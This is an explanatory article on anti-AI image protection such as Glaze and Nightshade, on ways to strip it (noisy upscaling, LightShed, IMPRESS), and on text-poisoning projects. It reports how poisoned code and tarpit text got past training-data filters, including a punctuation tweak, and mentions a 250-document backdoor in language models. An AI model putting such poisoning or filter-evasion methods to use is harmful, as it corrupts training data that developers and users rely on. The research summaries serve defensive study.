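Other tools like Glaze appeared in 2023. In March, researchers at VinAI, a Vietnamese laboratory, published Anti-DreamBooth, which alters photographs of a person to stop anyone from fine-tuning a model on them to make convincing fakes. Mist, by Chumeng Liang and Xiaoyu Wu, followed within months. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) classes Mist with Glaze as protection for artwork. Anti-DreamBooth and Mist both came out before the Nightshade paper, so neither could have drawn on it. Their developers showed in experiments that they interfered with fine-tuning, but the Glaze Project acknowledges that the Zurich group's removal method had significant results against both tools and Glaze.

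The company Sanative AI offers an "anti-AI watermark", a layer of visual noise meant to stop a model from learning from a picture. Like WebGlaze, it runs on a server, so users don't need a good computer. Anyone can use it for free after waiting in a queue, while paying members skip the queue and can process larger pictures. *Sanative Anti-AI Watermarking* calls watermarking a temporary solution and promises a gallery where users can reapply the newest version with one click. The company also hopes that image-hosting sites will build the watermark in. Its page doesn't mention Nightshade and gives no test results, so artists have only the company's claim that the watermark works.

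The Chicago team has had requests from dancers, composers, voice actors and writers. Each group needs a different kind of protection. Voice actors, for example, want to stop people from using their recordings to fake speech in their voices. The researchers told Chicago magazine that they would have to start from the beginning for each field.

Video looks closer to what Glaze already does, and VentureBeat reported in 2024 that the team was planning a defence for it. But one minute of film at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 frames, and glazing them all at 1.2 minutes each would take almost 29 hours. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so a mimic could average them to remove much of any alteration that varied between frames.

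### Poisoned text and the "poison AI" movement

By the summer of 2026, poisoning had supporters well beyond the art world. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to feed AI systems enough bad information to make them less useful. Their goal goes further than the Nightshade team's stated aim of getting developers to pay for licences.

Taylor and colleagues mention earlier research on fan fiction authors who tried to poison models without software, by writing sexually explicit stories so that a model trained on them would pick up unwanted material. Others have built tools that target web crawlers. In January 2025 a developer released Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that wastes a crawler's time and bandwidth by leading it through an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain is a service that supplies text and computer code that read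 normally but contain deliberate errors. Its developer runs a Reddit community to promote and discuss it.

These projects have one great advantage over Nightshade because a program can produce as many poisoned pages as a crawler requests, while every Nightshade picture starts with an image that someone has made.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits could pass the automatic filters that developers use to clean training data. They found fabricated facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. Even so, 93.6% of the samples passed the filters behind StarCoder2, a model for writing code, compared with 95.0% of real code from the website GitHub. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The filters evidently check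 the form of a document and not whether it is true.

The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three poisoning or tarpit addresses in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a dataset released for training language models. This is better evidence that poisoned material gets collected than anyone has for Nightshade, but it doesn't show that a model learned anything false. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model all taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors presumably vary from one document to the next, so 564 documents would have much less effect on any single thing the model learns.

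ShieldFont, a free typeface released in July 2026, is meant to pollute unauthorised AI training, according to *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026). A font normally changes only how letters look, while a crawler copies the characters stored in the page. To affect training on text, a page would have to store the wrong characters and use the font to display them as the right ones. Such a page would probably also confuse search engines and the screen readers that blind people use. No published experiment appears to show that ShieldFont has changed what a model learns.

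There is little evidence that Nightshade directly inspired either Poison Fountain or ShieldFont, but people who share such tools group them together. In a short Substack post from October 2026, *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, SugarRhi~ (2026) recommended ShieldFont to writers and Nightshade to photographers and visual artists. The post also recommended AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on hidden advertisements to mislead companies that track people online.

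## How the protections are removed, and whether an imperfect tool is worth having

Glaze and Nightshade work only if the perturbation is still in the picture when somebody trains on it. A mimic or a company can remove it by processing the picture first, which is called purification. Researchers have published several purification methods since 2023, and they disagree about whether tools with known weaknesses help artists or mislead them.

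### The first attempts

The Chicago team tried to defeat Glaze before releasing it. For the 2023 paper, the researchers added random noise to cloaked pictures and compressed them as JPEG files, since a cloak depends on small, exact changes to pixels that rougher changes might disrupt. They also tested robust training, in which the mimic trains the model on cloaked art to make it resistant to the cloaks. Artists still judged the protection successful more than 85% of the time. Noise and compression also damage the brushwork the mimic wants to copy.

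Glaze's own designers had thought of those countermeasures. Soon after the release, Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed the program in less than an hour and had told the developers how. Spawning runs a registry where artists can opt out of AI training, so it was promoting a different solution to the same problem.

The first removal method in a research paper, *IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), came that autumn. It was based on a side effect of cloaking. An image generator can encode a picture as features and then decode them back into pixels. An ordinary painting comes out looking much the same, but a cloaked Monet came out visibly changed and closer to the cloak's target style, because the decoder works only from the features.

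That gives the mimic a way to recognise a clean picture without ever having seen the original. IMPRESS searches for the picture x that solves

minimise ‖x − Dec(Φ(x))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, c) − p, 0)

Here c is the cloaked picture, Φ is the encoder and Dec is the decoder. The first term is small when encoding and decoding x leaves it unchanged, as it would an uncloaked painting. The second term keeps x looking like the picture the artist posted, using the same kind of penalty that Glaze uses to hide its changes.

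Cao and colleagues rebuilt Glaze from its published formulas and fine-tuned models on works from WikiArt. CLIP put the artist's genre among its three best guesses for 90.8% of imitations made from clean pictures, 42.5% from cloaked pictures and 87.0% from cloaked pictures that had been purified. In its own test, the Chicago team had found the right genre in at most 4% of imitations of cloaked art, so the rebuilt cloak was probably weaker than the real one and perhaps easier to remove.

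Cao and colleagues also tried to design a cloak that IMPRESS couldn't remove. They added a term to Glaze's formula that favours pictures that change little when the image generator encodes and decodes them. At moderate weights the term made little difference, and IMPRESS still restored the right genre in more than 80% of imitations. At a very high weight the cloak stopped working, and 77% of imitations had the right genre before any purification. The two aims seem to conflict, because a cloak works by making the picture's features differ from what a person sees, and that mismatch changes the picture when it is encoded and decoded.

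In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and found that purification had little effect except on the work of famous historical artists whom the base model already knew. A model that has learned Monet's style from thousands of pictures can presumably fill in what a partly cleaned picture lacks, but it has no such knowledge of a little-known illustrator. They also objected to the way the IMPRESS study measured success. When they purified pictures that had never been cloaked, the imitations got worse, which suggests that the process also removes some of the artist's style.

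### Ten artists, three tools and four removal methods

Hönig and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind answered the first two objections with the design of their study. They used human raters instead of CLIP. Five of their ten artists were living people on the portfolio site ArtStation who were unlikely to appear much in the base model's training data. The other five were historical, including Albrecht Dürer, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper.

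The researchers protected 18 works by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in turn, with each tool at its strongest setting, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected images. They assumed that an artist had no unprotected work online, which favours the tools. Then they repeated the process with four methods of removing the protection.

The simplest method was to add a little random noise. DiffPure, an existing technique, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Such a model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to replace anything unusual, including a perturbation, with something more typical. Noisy upscaling also adds noise, but removes it with a model built to enlarge small pictures. The Chicago team had already tested an upscaler on compressed pictures and reported that Glaze survived. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the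 upscaler magnified compression marks but could handle noise far better, because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures. The last method, IMPRESS++, was a more elaborate version of IMPRESS.

For each of ten prompts, five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared an imitation made from an artist's protected works with one made from the same artist's unprotected works. They chose the picture of higher quality and, separately, the one that better matched the artist's style. The table gives the share of votes that imitations of protected art won, first for quality and then for style. Half of the votes would mean the protection had no effect, and almost none would mean it worked perfectly.

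| Removal method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Random noise | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
| DiffPure | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |
| Best of the four | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% | 57% / 52% |

With noisy upscaling, the median artist's rate was above 40% for every tool. If 0% counts as full protection and 50% as none, Glaze gave about half of full protection before anyone tried to remove it, and about a fifth after noisy upscaling.

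The last row makes the tools look slightly worse than useless because the comparison was uneven. For each prompt, the researchers compared the raters' favorite of four imitations with a single attempt from unprotected art. The best of four attempts should win more than half of such comparisons. The result still fairly reflects what a patient mimic can do, since he can also try several methods and keep the best result.

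Noisy upscaling worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%), so the main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it. But results varied a lot between artists. When noisy upscaling was used against Glaze, imitations of one living artist won only 12% of the votes for quality, while imitations of Alphonse Mucha, a Czech painter known for his posters, won 56%. Removal tended to fail with artists the model imitated badly even when it was trained on their unprotected works, and those artists have less to fear from mimicry.

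Mechanical Turk workers may miss differences in style that would be obvious to an illustrator. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as raters, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. A few did agree that the methods had worked on their own styles. The researchers also argued that ordinary people's opinions matter because they are the potential customers. An artist may lose a sale if the buyer can't tell an imitation from her work, even if other artists can.

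The Glaze team had the opposite problem because its raters came from the community that had asked for the tool. Neither study used expert judges without a stake in the result.

### Why a different training script was enough

The table's first row is the most awkward for Glaze because the mimic did not try to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues reported that about 30% of these imitations beat those made from unprotected art. They calculated that the figure could have been at most 10% in the Chicago team's own tests, where 6% of imitations succeeded with Glaze and 4% failed without it. An imitation of cloaked art should win only if it succeeded or its rival failed, so the limit is the sum of the two percentages.

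The two teams' scripts differed slightly in software and settings. The Chicago team's script also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper had reported version 2.1. That script produced clearly worse imitations from unprotected art, and Hönig and colleagues suspected that the older model was the main reason.

The difference comes from how well the rest of the model learns from a picture's features. The encoder can't explain it, because both versions use the same one, so a cloak shifts the features equally in both. A cloak moves them only part of the way to another style, so much of the artist's own style remains, and a better training set-up probably recovers more of it. A weak set-up also makes any protection look good, because if an imitation of unprotected art is barely acceptable, a small disturbance is enough to make it fail.

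The researchers didn't change one setting at a time, so nobody knows how much each difference contributed. The answer hardly matters to an artist, since she can't choose which script a mimic will use. The Zurich script was a standard one from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and code, and nobody had designed it to defeat Glaze.

### The Chicago team's answer

The Glaze Project thanked Hönig and colleagues in Zurich for their rigour and confirmed part of their results. In the project's own tests, noisy upscaling significantly damaged version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0's. Hönig and colleagues found version 2.0 no better than its predecessor for the one cartoonist they tested, but the Glaze Project considers smooth cartoon art the most vulnerable kind.

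The team's main technical objection was that noisy upscaling destroys the art along with the cloak. They compared the method to firing a shotgun at a painting and having a model fill in the holes. The more of the cloak it removes, the more of the picture is the model's guesswork. Cartoons come through well because flat colours are easy to guess, but the team reported heavy losses in faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work.

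But the Zurich raters saw imitations from models trained on such pictures and still chose them more than 40% of the time. The Chicago team had also based its first examples on its own version of the method. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added new results and acknowledged that their code produced better pictures.

The team released Glaze 2.1 to resist noisy upscaling. The release included a few samples of protected photographs, textured art and smooth art, but no new study with raters, so its strength is hard to compare with the figures in the table. Glaze 2.1 can't help with pictures that artists posted before it came out, unless they replace them. Hönig and colleagues pointed out that even then, an internet archive may hold the old copy.

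### Learning the pattern of a perturbation

Noisy upscaling processes every picture the same way, protected or not. *LightShed*, which Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge developed with colleagues in Darmstadt and San Antonio, looks for the perturbation. The researchers ran ordinary pictures through the public tools to collect pairs of clean and protected images.

They used these pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version. Here, the network learns to leave out the dog or the castle and rebuild only the perturbation. The program then calculates the entropy of the result, a measure of how much information it contains, which should be very low for an untreated picture. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program classes the picture as protected and subtracts the rebuilt perturbation from it.

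*LightShed* reports that its program detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures in tests and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. These figures measure only detection, which is easier than restoring the original picture. The paper also reports that the program effectively removed Nightshade's changes and worked against Glaze.

The result contradicts the Glaze Project's claim to artists that an attacker would struggle to find the change Glaze makes because it is different in each picture. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster agreed that the changes look different from one image to the next, but disputed that this makes them hard to find, because the same process makes them all. A more random perturbation would be harder to learn, but it might make the picture unrecognisable to people.

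In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined what makes the perturbations detectable. They treated nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade and with both, and studied how *LightShed*'s network responded to each version. They also analysed the fine patterns in another 42 pictures. Random noise spreads evenly in all directions, but the changes from Glaze and Nightshade followed the main directions of each picture's lines and textures. That probably helps hide them from people, but it also makes them regular enough for a network to learn.

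Using both tools made detection easier. Martin and colleagues applied Nightshade first and then Glaze, as the Chicago team recommends. Nine pictures are too few to show how large the effect is in general, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second layer makes a picture safer from removal.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) later tested *LightShed* independently in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* and concluded that it had failed to remove Mist from photographs of cats. They used a version that *LightShed*'s developers had trained for Mist, then trained a model on the processed photographs to generate new images of the cats. Raters preferred the images generated from unprotected photographs in over 85% of comparisons.

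Another possible explanation is that *LightShed* damaged the pictures instead of failing to clean them, since the same raters saw no statistically significant difference between images from unprotected photographs and images from photographs that still had Mist on them. But the first of the two rating studies had just 15 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a difference. Either way, a very high detection rate for one tool doesn't guarantee good removal for another.

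The team behind LightShed gives its code only to people who request it for research. Team member Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi told the University of Cambridge that he saw the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with other scientists. But TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". The Glaze Project's list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and noisy upscaling but not LightShed.

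### Removal with ordinary image models

Pleimling and colleagues set out to show that specialised removal programs were no longer necessary. They used general-purpose models that edit pictures from written instructions, including FLUX and the image model in OpenAI's GPT-4o, to clean protected pictures. The models needed no extra training and no information about the protection, and they worked to some degree against all six schemes in the study. Those schemes included Mist, watermarks and protection against deepfakes, but not Glaze.

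One experiment used 19 protected Van Gogh paintings to repeat other researchers' attack on Mist. Their program, INSIGHT, uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to what people see in it. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of imitations with the protection intact, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX. Even after FLUX, his style was its first guess for only 4.1%. Van Gogh is also a poor test case because base models have already learned his style, an objection the Chicago team raised in its reply to IMPRESS.

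GPT-4o removed the protection from cat photographs so well that raters usually found the resulting images more convincing than those from unprotected photographs. That is enough for a mimic who only wants a convincing cat. But a model that redraws a picture to look more like a typical good one could also smooth away the peculiarities of an illustrator's style, which the cat experiment didn't test.

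In general, newer and larger models removed more of the protection. This is bad for artists because companies improve image models for reasons unrelated to Glaze, and mimics can use those models without inventing a removal method themselves.

Pleimling and colleagues also looked at whether a protection can anticipate this kind of removal. They modified UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces from deepfake editing, so that it tested each version of the perturbation against one of the cleaning models during the calculation. The protection then survived on about 17% of the pictures, or three out of 17.

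They had more hope for perturbations that change broad areas of a picture gradually, since cleaning mostly affects fine detail. *BlurGuard* (2025), a method for protecting pictures from AI editing, relies very little on fine detail. It reports that the protection withstood all seven removal methods in its developers' tests, and that removal sometimes made it stronger. The result is promising, but Glaze and Mist had also passed their developers' tests against several kinds of removal.

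### When the mimic edits the picture instead

All these methods prepare pictures for training. A person who wants a variation on one painting can skip training and give the painting to an image-to-image tool with a prompt. The June 2025 study *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* tested whether protection interferes with this. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to repaint WikiArt pictures in unrelated styles, once from the original and once from a protected copy, and measured how well each result fitted the prompt with two automatic scores.

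For Glaze, the result from the protected copy matched the prompt at least as well as the result from the unprotected original in 54% of cases by one score and 57% by the other. The figures for Mist were almost identical. For PhotoGuard, which its developers designed specifically to prevent editing, they were 78% and 68% on a set of photographs.

The researchers suggest that the perturbation can help the editor. An image-to-image tool adds noise to a picture and then removes it under the guidance of the prompt, replacing the noisiest areas with new content. A perturbation adds a little more noise, so the prompt has more influence over the result.

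The Glaze results support a more modest conclusion, that the cloak didn't hinder these edits but hardly helped them. The protected copy did at least as well as the unprotected one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the cloak had no effect. The scores measured only how well the result fitted the prompt, not how much of the artist's work remained in it. The study also didn't test fine-tuning, which Glaze is mainly meant to disrupt.

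### Moving first

The general argument against these tools is older than Glaze. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made it in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) against Fawkes, the Chicago laboratory's face-cloaking program, and its rival LowKey. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the Zurich study.

They described cloaking as a game in rounds. In each round, the user alters her new photographs and posts them, and a company downloads them. The user has to choose her alterations before she knows how the company will train its model. The company can choose its training method afterwards and apply it to every photograph it has ever collected.

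A company that knows about the tool can run public photographs through it and train a model to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar features. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained such a model on half of the people in a set of celebrity photographs, and it recognised other users despite their cloaks. The researchers could also pick out the cloaked pictures almost perfectly.

A company that has never heard of the tool can still get past it by switching to a newer model. Fawkes, which cloaks photos against facial recognition, came out in July 2020. It did not work against MagFace, a recognition method published in March 2021, even though MagFace was not designed to defeat cloaks.

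Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there would be no arms race, because Fawkes users can't respond once a company defeats the cloaks on photographs it already has. The company can train on those photographs and ignore newer ones, since people's faces change slowly. A better version of Fawkes would come too late for the people in them. The researchers saw new laws as the only hope for users.

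The argument applies only partly to art. A mimic with 20 old cloaked pictures and a working removal method can copy the style in them, so an artist whose style has settled is in the same position as a Fawkes user. But most artists in the Chicago team's survey said their style had changed, and a mimic needs new pictures to copy each new style.

Temporary protection is also more useful to artists than to people who fear facial recognition, who want to stay unrecognised for decades. An illustrator may be losing commissions to an imitator this year, so a cloak that holds for 18 months could protect income even if it fails later. The Chicago team makes this argument, saying that artists suffer harm every day and that a tool can have a large effect even if someone eventually breaks it.

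But a temporary cloak has to work from the start. Hönig and colleagues noted that their best methods used only techniques that already existed when the tools came out, so even an unskilled mimic could have defeated Glaze from the first day. If so, there may never have been 18 safe months. That depends on how many mimics bother to defeat it, and there seems to be no data on this. A hobbyist who gets a strange result on his first attempt may give up or choose another artist. However, people share fine-tuned models, as Ogbogu Kalu did with the one he trained on Hollie Mengert's illustrations, so one persistent mimic can supply everyone else.

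### False security or a spam filter

Hönig and colleagues argue that the protection is weak and can leave artists worse off, because an artist who trusts it may publish work she would otherwise have kept back. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had made the same argument about privacy-conscious people who would not have posted photographs without Fawkes.

The Glaze Project replied that "security is an ongoing battle" and that people are better off with antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters even though all of them sometimes fail. It took the Zurich paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might one day fail. That overstates the paper, which calls for much stronger evidence before developers promote such tools to the public and for work on other kinds of protection.

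The comparison with spam filters is right that a tool can be useful without stopping everything, but it leaves out what happens after a failure. When a new kind of spam gets past a filter, the company updates the filter to catch later messages, and the spam that already got through does little further harm. With Glaze, the artwork at risk has already been published. It is more like an encrypted letter that somebody has copied and can keep until he learns how to read it.

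The team replies that artists will update the program and glaze their pictures again. This helps against a mimic who later downloads the new versions, but it doesn't protect copies that people already have. Reprocessing a portfolio of 200 pictures may also take hours or days.

The critics' argument about false security assumes that artists would post less without Glaze, but most of them need to keep posting. If they will post a picture anyway, even a weak cloak is better than none. The harm falls on artists who would otherwise hold back. There could be many of them, since about half of the artists in the Chicago team's survey had cut down on posting or expected to. Nobody seems to have measured whether Glaze changed how much they posted.

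How much artists trust Glaze also depends on what its developers tell them. The Glaze Project says that Glaze is not a permanent solution, and cites Radiya-Dixit's paper as the reason. It describes the program as a necessary first step while laws and regulations catch up. Both sides therefore expect Glaze to fail eventually and look to the law for lasting protection.

The same web page lists added noise among the simple treatments that don't break Glaze. The Zurich table roughly supports this for noise alone, which raised the imitations' share of the votes by only a few points. But noise followed by an ordinary upscaler does work, and a reader of the list could easily conclude that simple treatments in general don't.

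The Chicago team believes that most or all artists understand that the contest will continue. It knows many artists but has published no survey on this. Some artists who were reluctant to take part in the Zurich study may have known about the weaknesses and not wanted to publicise them. Others may have trusted Glaze's developers and distrusted anyone trying to break it. Neither reason shows that they knew how likely the cloak was to fail on their own pictures, which the program gives them no way to check.

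On this evidence, Glaze is worth using for an artist who is going to post her work anyway and doesn't mind the processing time or the slight marks it leaves. It will spoil some careless attempts at mimicry. But Glaze is a poor reason to publish a picture she would otherwise keep offline, because anyone who downloads the picture can wait for a better removal method.

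## How model developers could adapt, and what they are known to have done

Someone who wants to mimic one illustrator's style needs her pictures, so they have to get past the Glaze cloak on them. A company training a base model has hundreds of millions of pictures and doesn't need any particular one. If some may contain Nightshade's poison, the company can ignore the risk, discard the treated pictures, clean them or pay artists for a licence.

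### What each choice gives the artist

Ignoring poisoned images does a developer no harm unless enough of them enter the training run to change what a word means to the model. Suppose a company unknowingly trains on an illustrator's treated picture of a dragon. She can't tell whether the perturbation worked on the company's encoder. If it did, the model learns little about how she really paints, even if "dragon" keeps its usual meaning. Otherwise, the model learns as much from her picture as from an untreated one.

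A company that discards the dragon painting keeps it out of training, as the artist wanted when she used robots.txt, but doesn't pay her. The company has to run a detector over its whole collection, and it loses any ordinary pictures that the detector flags by mistake. At least one tool, ArtShield, is designed to get pictures excluded this way. *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025) describes how it embeds an invisible watermark like the ones image generators put in their own output. The watermark doesn't corrupt a model, but it should lead a developer who filters out AI-made pictures to skip the painting too.

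Cleaning is the worst outcome for the artist, because the company uses a picture that she posted in the belief that it was protected. A detector such as LightShed lets a company either discard treated pictures or clean them. For a base model, cleaning one painting among 600 million pictures is hardly worth the effort. Cleaning makes more sense when treated pictures are a large share of the good ones available, as might be true of a film studio's pictures of its own characters.

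The Chicago team hopes companies will license artists' work, which depends partly on the price. Licensing a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic would cost $6 million at one cent per image, ten times the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion, and most artists would presumably want more. If poisoning were the only pressure on a company, filtering and failed training runs would have to cost it millions before licensing became cheaper.

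A company can also put off the decision by training on pictures it collected before Nightshade came out. Shan told Keegan in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if companies stopped scraping for a while, since they probably had more data than they needed. He expected them to start again eventually, because models would need newer data to stay current.

### The defences that Nightshade's developers tested

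Shan, Ding and colleagues tried five defences that a developer might use against their poison.

| Defence | What the developer does | Result against Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Removes examples the model finds unusually hard to learn | Finds 47% of the poison |
| Image-caption match | Removes pictures that don't fit their captions | Finds 47% |
| Concept frequency | Looks for words that suddenly become more common | Finds under 32% |
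| Gradients | Looks for examples that push the model in an unusual direction | Finds under 32% |
| Recaptioning | Replaces every caption with one that another model writes | Lowers attack success by under 6 percentage points |

Developers could try to filter out poisoned images by their training loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. A model already trained on dogs should have an unusually high loss on a dog photo whose features look like a cat's. But web data also contains many clean examples that are just as hard to learn, such as odd crops, abstract paintings and images with unrelated captions. A stricter loss threshold would catch more poison but also remove more of these clean examples, including unusual pictures that add something the rest of the data lacks.

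The second filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image. It caught 89% of the poison when the researchers simply put wrong captions on pictures, because a cat labelled "dog" gets a low score. CLIP still classifies Nightshade's altered picture of a dog as a dog, because the perturbation targets the generator's encoder rather than CLIP.

Checking for words that appear unusually often works only if developers know how common each word should be. That changes from one collection to the next, for instance when a film about dragons comes out, and a hundred extra dragon pictures are easy to miss. Developers could also compare gradients, the directions in which individual examples would adjust the model during training. Poisoned examples for the same word should have similar gradients, but diffusion training adds a random amount of noise to each picture at each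 step, which probably makes the gradients too variable to separate poison from clean data.

Removing 47% of the poison can still leave enough for the attack to work. If artists get 200 poisoned samples for a word into an update, 106 remain after filtering, and in the original tests 50 were enough to succeed 70% to 80% of the time. To compensate, artists would need to post about twice as many pictures, or nine times as many if the filter found 89% of the poison.

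A developer could use several filters together. If the loss filter and the caption filter made unrelated mistakes, together they would find about 72% of the poisoned images, but they would also discard more clean images than either would alone.

### Why developers write new captions

Generating new captions for training images hardly weakened Nightshade, because its captions are already correct. Recaptioning would completely defeat the cruder attack of posting images with false captions, since a picture of a cat with alt text about dogs would get a new caption about a cat.

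Recaptioning is now widespread. Wu and colleagues checked the documentation of 13 image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. They found no information about data or captions for SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. Of the other ten, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 used captions written by another model. OpenAI and Google had their own captioning models, and the rest used public ones.

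Developers began training on generated captions before the Nightshade paper appeared in October 2023, so they did not adopt the practice because of Nightshade. Wu and colleagues date DALL-E 3 to August 2023 and Huawei's PixArt-α to September. OpenAI's stated reason was quality, as it had found that models trained on generated captions performed significantly better than those trained on scraped text.

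Replacing alt text with generated captions may still have made poisoning harder in a way that the original test didn't measure. Alt text often leaves out what a picture shows, whereas a good captioning model mentions the dragon in every picture that has one. This produces more clean examples for "dragon", so it takes more poisoned pictures to outweigh them. Detailed captions also mention other things in the picture, such as the sky or a castle, which spreads the effect of each poisoned picture over more words. Nobody seems to have measured how much these changes matter.

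Recaptioning also exposes developers to Wu and colleagues' own attack, which alters pictures so that a captioning model misdescribes them, for example by calling a statue a cat. Three public captioning models made the intended mistake for about 72% of altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 91% of those from a collection of more detailed photographs. The researchers updated Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX on pictures that had fooled a captioning model, and between 94% and 99% of the images these generators then produced failed to show what the prompt named. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, 25 such pictures per word were enough to push the figure above 60%. The attack also fooled commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft more than 73% of the time.

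Wu and colleagues found that simple changes to the picture disrupted most of these attacks, but that an attacker could prepare for them. Cleaning with DiffPure was more effective, but it led to worse captions for the cleaned pictures. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, raising the cost of training on scraped images, which is also the Chicago laboratory's goal for Nightshade.

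This attack has a drawback for artists that Nightshade doesn't. It misleads the captioning model, but the generator probably still trains on an artist's statue much as she made it. The attack corrupts what the generator learns about cats, but the generator still learns from her statue.

### Making the encoder harder to fool

The filters in the 2023 tests failed largely because they relied on detection tools that the poison wasn't designed to affect. Detectors trained on Nightshade's output avoid that problem. Glaze and Nightshade also both depend on an encoder whose output changes a lot when the pixels change a little, and a developer could remove that weakness.

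*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents an encoder designed to resist the changes such tools make to pictures. To test it against Nightshade, the researchers fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, varying the share that were poisoned and the strength of the perturbation. They also measured how well the autoencoder could rebuild pictures treated with Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard. They report that the new encoder made models more robust in both kinds of test.

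A company with such an encoder wouldn't need to find treated pictures, because the encoder would process them almost as if they were untreated. This would work for the whole collection, including pictures that artists posted years earlier. But the other parts of an existing generator were trained on the old encoder's features, so the new encoder must produce nearly the same features for ordinary pictures, or the company has to retrain the rest of the generator. Results from a fine-tuning set of 10,000 pictures don't show whether the benefit would hold in a full training run.

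### What companies have said

MIT Technology Review got no answers to its questions about Nightshade in October 2023. For a later article on the laboratory, it contacted the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but only OpenAI replied, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. OpenAI's spokesperson wouldn't discuss poisoning directly, but said the company was always looking for ways to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse".

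OpenAI's reply suggests that it knew about the tools and regarded them as a security problem. 80 Level, a site for digital artists, took the word "abuse" as a sign that the tools work, but the reply is weak evidence for that. A bank would call a phishing email abuse even if no customer had fallen for it, and a company can work on its defences before any attack has succeeded.

Companies have been more open about where their pictures come from. Adobe states that it trained its Firefly generator on public-domain works and on Adobe Stock, whose contributors it pays. It also says it does not use what artists post on Behance, its portfolio site. Januseva and Zarina list Meta, X and Pinterest among the platforms that have changed their terms to allow training on users' posts. Meta's opt-out form on Instagram covers only future posts and isn't available in many places, including the United States.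 Pinterest trains its generator on users' pictures by default, regardless of when they were posted, so it has plenty of work from before Glaze was released.

Instagram was also the most popular platform among the artists Januseva and Zarina surveyed: 34 of the 36 who post their work online use it. Only two artists in the survey used Nightshade, so if the sample is even roughly typical, Meta has little reason to worry about poisoned images on its own platform.

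OpenAI has argued that it could not build tools like ChatGPT without copyrighted material, and Stability AI has argued in court that its models' output is pastiche. A list of 16,000 artists whose work Midjourney collected has become public, and it includes living illustrators who have worked for Nintendo and Hasbro.

### Which changes came from poisoning

Wu and colleagues' survey is the best evidence on whether Nightshade pushed developers away from scraped pictures. Nine of the ten documented models had used pictures from the internet. Six of the ten came out after the Nightshade app, so at least five of those six relied partly on internet pictures. Their developers may have collected the pictures before the app came out, but they had not switched to licensed data alone.

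Adobe and Getty Images were already offering generators trained on licensed pictures more than two months before Nightshade came out. They advertised the licensed data to reassure customers worried about copyright. OpenAI instead offered to help pay the legal costs of business customers sued over copyright, which allowed it to keep using unlicensed data and accept the risk.

DALL-E 3 had also begun to refuse some prompts. Shan, Nightshade's lead developer, said it wouldn't accept an artist's name unless the artist was born before the 20th century "or something". He attributed this to lawsuits. Refusing a name doesn't remove the artist's pictures from the training set, and a user may be able to get a similar result by describing the brushwork.

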